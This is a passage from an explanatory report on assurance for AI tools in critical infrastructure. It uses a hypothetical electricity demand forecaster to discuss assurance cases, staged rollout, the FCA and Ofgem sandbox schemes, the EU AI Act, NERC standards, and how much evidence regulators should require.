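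| **Model:** errors have a standard deviation of 20 MW or less, including in freezing hours | Replay of three winters; 196 days in shadow mode | The shadow period had only six freezing evenings, and heat pumps are spreading |
| **Monitoring:** staff will question an error above 47 MW in time to start the slow plant | Automatic comparison with a simpler forecast; staff caught 12 of 20 planted errors | Staff missed eight errors even though they knew it was a drill |
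| **Fallback:** staff can schedule without the tool at any hour | The simpler forecast runs every day; staff used it in four drills with 116 MW in reserve | That much reserve may not be available on the coldest evenings |

A reviewer should reject this case. If the weather company's predictions were 3 °C too high everywhere, the forecast would be 60 MW too low, which is more than the reserve covers. Staff also missed 40% of the planted errors in the drill, which contradicts the claim about monitoring.

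The operator can repair it by getting better evidence or by making a smaller claim. For better evidence, it could, for example, buy predictions from a second company and have a program alert staff when the two sets of predictions differ by more than 1.5 °C. A smaller claim might be that the tool may advise only in hours with at least 80 MW in reserve. That reserve would cover the 60 MW error, but not if an ordinary error of more than 20 MW in the same direction were added to it.

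The case also has to account for whether its parts can fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious input error during the winter, a 40% chance that staff miss it, and a 30% chance that it falls on an evening with too little reserve. If these are independent, the chance of a shortage is 0.6%. But a cold front makes unusual forecasts look normal and also uses up reserve. If input errors tend to occur during cold fronts, and this raises the chance that staff miss the error to 80% and the chance of too little reserve to 90%, the chance of a shortage is 3.6%, six times as high.

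### Changes that reopen the case

The approval covers the tool and its surroundings as they were on the day of the review. Later changes can affect one part of the argument or all of it.

| Change | Sub-claims to review | Level of access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| A new weather feed | Inputs and model; fallback too, if it uses the same feed | Shadow mode for the version with the new feed |
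| A retrained model | Model and monitoring | The approved version keeps advising |
| Permission to change the schedule | All four, and the main claim | Advice |
| A smaller reserve | All four, because each depends on how large an error the operator can absorb | Advice with the old reserve |

A full review after every monthly retraining would be impractical, so the operator can agree in advance that a new version needs only a short check if its forecasts for a set of standard evenings stay within 10 MW of those from the last fully reviewed version. The case should also have an expiry date, because heat pumps will change demand even if the tool stays the same.

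Operators don't always know when a tool has changed. Respondents to an engagement paper from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, complained that suppliers continuously update large models without making the changes visible to users (*Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing*, 2025). A contract would solve most of this problem if it required notice of each update and let the operator keep the old version while checking the new one.

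### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA runs one of the few formal routes from testing into live use. Its Supercharged Sandbox is for firms still experimenting with AI, and its separate AI Live Testing is for firms ready to use AI in live markets. Firms in AI Live Testing get tailored support from the FCA and from Advai, a London company that specialises in automated testing of AI. According to Retail Banker International (2026), the trials involve real customers in a controlled live-market setting.

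The first group began work in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl. The FCA (2026) then chose eight more: Barclays, Experian, UBS, Lloyds Banking Group (through Scottish Widows), GoCardless, Aereve, Coadjute and Palindrome. In April 2026 they started testing uses that include investment support, credit score insights, money laundering detection, and agents that make payments.

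The scheme has not yet published results of its own. Testing is due to finish at the end of 2026, and an evaluation report is due in the first quarter of 2027. The closest thing to findings so far is the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), dated 19 October, which combines lessons from AI Live Testing with lessons from supervision and talks with industry. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the FCA document contains 20 brief case studies, which the FCA describes as illustrative. These can show what goes wrong in some firms, but not how often it happens.

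A grid operator would recognise several of the failures at UK financial firms. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms put tools into use before deciding who was responsible for them. Staff at these firms had no clear way to raise risks, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. The FCA cited as good practice a firm whose independent ethics panel reviews proposed uses before deployment.

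The FCA also wants firms to report significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-misses would be especially useful in a staged rollout. If a forecast is 45 MW too low and the reserve covers the shortfall, customers keep their power and the operator gets evidence about whether the tool is ready for the next level of access.

Most financial firms that use AI agents seem to have kept them at the advice level. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

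A grid operator would have to adapt the scheme. A bank can offer a new tool to 1% of its customers, compare them with the rest, and compensate anyone the tool harms. But a regional demand forecast feeds one schedule that everyone shares, so the operator has to limit its trial by hour, by district, or by how many megawatts the tool may change.

### Ofgem's Energy Regulation Sandbox

Ofgem's Energy Regulation Sandbox also hosts live trials, but Ofgem describes it as a way to test solutions that need flexibility in the rules. A company might use it to try a new kind of tariff that current rules don't allow, whether or not the product involves AI. The FCA's scheme instead helps firms work out whether an AI tool behaves well enough under existing rules.

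The hypothetical forecaster probably doesn't need any rule relaxed, because operators already forecast demand. The Energy Regulation Sandbox would therefore be a poor fit, and Ofgem's AI technical sandbox doesn't extend to live systems. None of the four schemes Ofgem lists is a direct equivalent of AI Live Testing, so the operator would have to run shadow mode and the later levels without a dedicated support scheme.

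The UK government plans a cross-economy scheme called the AI Growth Lab, and announced legislation for it in the 2026 King's Speech. The scheme would test AI products in real-world settings and allow temporary changes to some rules. Respondents to Ofgem's consultation asked for a clear path from sandbox testing to deployment and good routing between schemes, so at least some companies see the gap between testing and deployment as a practical problem.

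### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the most specific of the legal requirements, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must address attacks that use poisoned training data or adversarial inputs. If a system keeps learning after it goes live, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs feed back into its later inputs, a problem similar to the one with the household payments.

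These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The list includes safety components in the supply of electricity. A tool that decides when to disconnect a line is much more likely to fit that description than a forecasting tool that only advises staff a day ahead, which may well fall outside it. A British operator with no EU business would not normally have to comply for either tool.

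In Great Britain, the main duties are not specific to AI. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, designated operators of essential services must take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to the systems they rely on. Energy companies must also meet their licence conditions, and Ofgem can fine them up to 10% of turnover for a breach. Ofgem warns that using AI neither excuses nor mitigates a breach, and that a company can't pass its accountability to a supplier.

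Ofgem's AI guidance is advisory, and the law prevails where the two conflict. But when Ofgem judges compliance, it may consider whether a company followed recognised standards, so ignoring voluntary advice carries some legal risk.

In the United States, the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are mandatory for covered owners and operators of the high-voltage grid. They require controls on access, suppliers and software changes, and the most important control centres must also test many changes before installing them. The standards' core definition covers equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A day-ahead forecaster may not meet that definition, since a bad forecast takes hours to cause a shortage. But many of the same duties apply if the operator installs the forecaster inside a control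 centre's protected network.

A forecaster can therefore cause a power cut and still fall outside the strictest rules in both the EU and the US. Those rules sensibly focus on equipment that acts directly or quickly, so an operator can't treat legal compliance as proof that the forecaster is ready.

### What standards bodies advise

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and has since issued a European Standard on the same subject, EN 304 223. The specification sets out 13 principles that cover a system from design to the end of its life. Both documents are voluntary, and following them does not by itself create a legal presumption that a system complies with Article 15. Ofgem's May 2026 guidance still refers to TS 104 223, so an operator should check which of the two documents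 its supplier claims to meet.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on two relevant documents. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Its control overlays, outlined in an August 2025 concept paper, adapt an existing catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI, including the predictive models that a demand forecaster uses. Neither document binds a private utility. An operator who writes either into a contract should name the version, because draft requirements can change.

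CISA and its partners point out that international AI standards are mostly designed for office and business IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. Certification to a general AI standard can be good evidence that a supplier manages its software well, but it isn't evidence that staff will catch a 60 MW error before 10 am.

### How much proof is too much?

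Companies that want to deploy AI argue that heavy requirements can keep useful tools out of service without making anyone safer. The strongest version of this argument is that the existing forecasting method, which the tool would replace, also makes mistakes but doesn't have to pass a new review every year. One firm told the FCA that people expect an AI tool to be nearly perfect, even when it would already do better than a person reasonably could. Respondents also described trials that succeed technically and then stall, partly because senior managers fear personal consequences if something goes wrong.

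Delay costs money too. Xinhua put the savings from Open Climate Fix's forecasting tool at £30 million a year in reserve costs. At that rate, delaying such a tool by six months would forgo about £15 million. Large companies can afford to validate every model, but a start-up may run out of money before it finishes. Requiring proof of live performance before allowing any live use is also circular, because some of that evidence can come only from live use.

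Even so, many companies want clearer rules more than weaker ones. TheCityUK, which represents financial firms, says its members want to know how existing requirements apply to specific uses of AI. Some would welcome non-binding examples, while others want further clarification only where there is a demonstrated problem.

One argument for requiring evidence before giving a tool more access is that the people who bear the risk have no say in its use. A household that loses heating on a freezing night did not choose the forecasting tool and cannot switch to another grid. Ofgem states that AI systems cannot be fully tested, so an operator that skips the tests it can do adds avoidable uncertainty to what it can't remove. Once staff, contracts and reserve levels depend on a tool, withdrawing it is also much harder than refusing it would have been.

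Some politicians think regulators ask for too little. Computer Weekly's *More finance firms join FCA's AI testing initiative* quotes a report in which MPs on the Treasury Committee accuse financial regulators of "not doing enough" about AI and exposing the public to potentially serious harm. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the description of the Bank's approach as "wait-and-see" and said it had invested heavily in analysing the risks.

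A rough calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. If six months of extra testing costs £15 million in lost savings and a serious failure would cost £300 million, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that failure by more than five percentage points. A reduction that large seems unlikely from a second winter in shadow mode for a tool that only advises staff. It is much more plausible from a first adversarial test of a tool that is about to control the schedule by itself.

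The evidence required should therefore depend on how much harm the tool could cause when it is wrong. Respondents to the FCA proposed similar thresholds, based on how critical a decision is and how much autonomy the AI has. Respondents to Ofgem wanted proportionate requirements that become stricter for critical national infrastructure. Under such a system, a start-up's tool could enter shadow mode with little more than a security check and a connection that cannot send anything back. It would need the full assurance case before anyone relied on its forecasts.

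A start-up earns little from a tool in shadow mode. Even at the advice level, the operator would probably keep its old reserve for a while, which would delay most of the savings. The operator could pay for the trial, since it will benefit from the evidence whether or not it buys the tool.

Suppliers and operators can also divide the testing. A supplier can test its model once against a standard set of attacks and share the results with every customer. Each operator then has to test only what is specific to its own grid, such as its weather feeds, staff and fallback. Some of the FCA's respondents wanted standardised evaluation methods to use with outside suppliers in this way. Such methods would help small suppliers most, because they can least afford to repeat the same tests for every customer.
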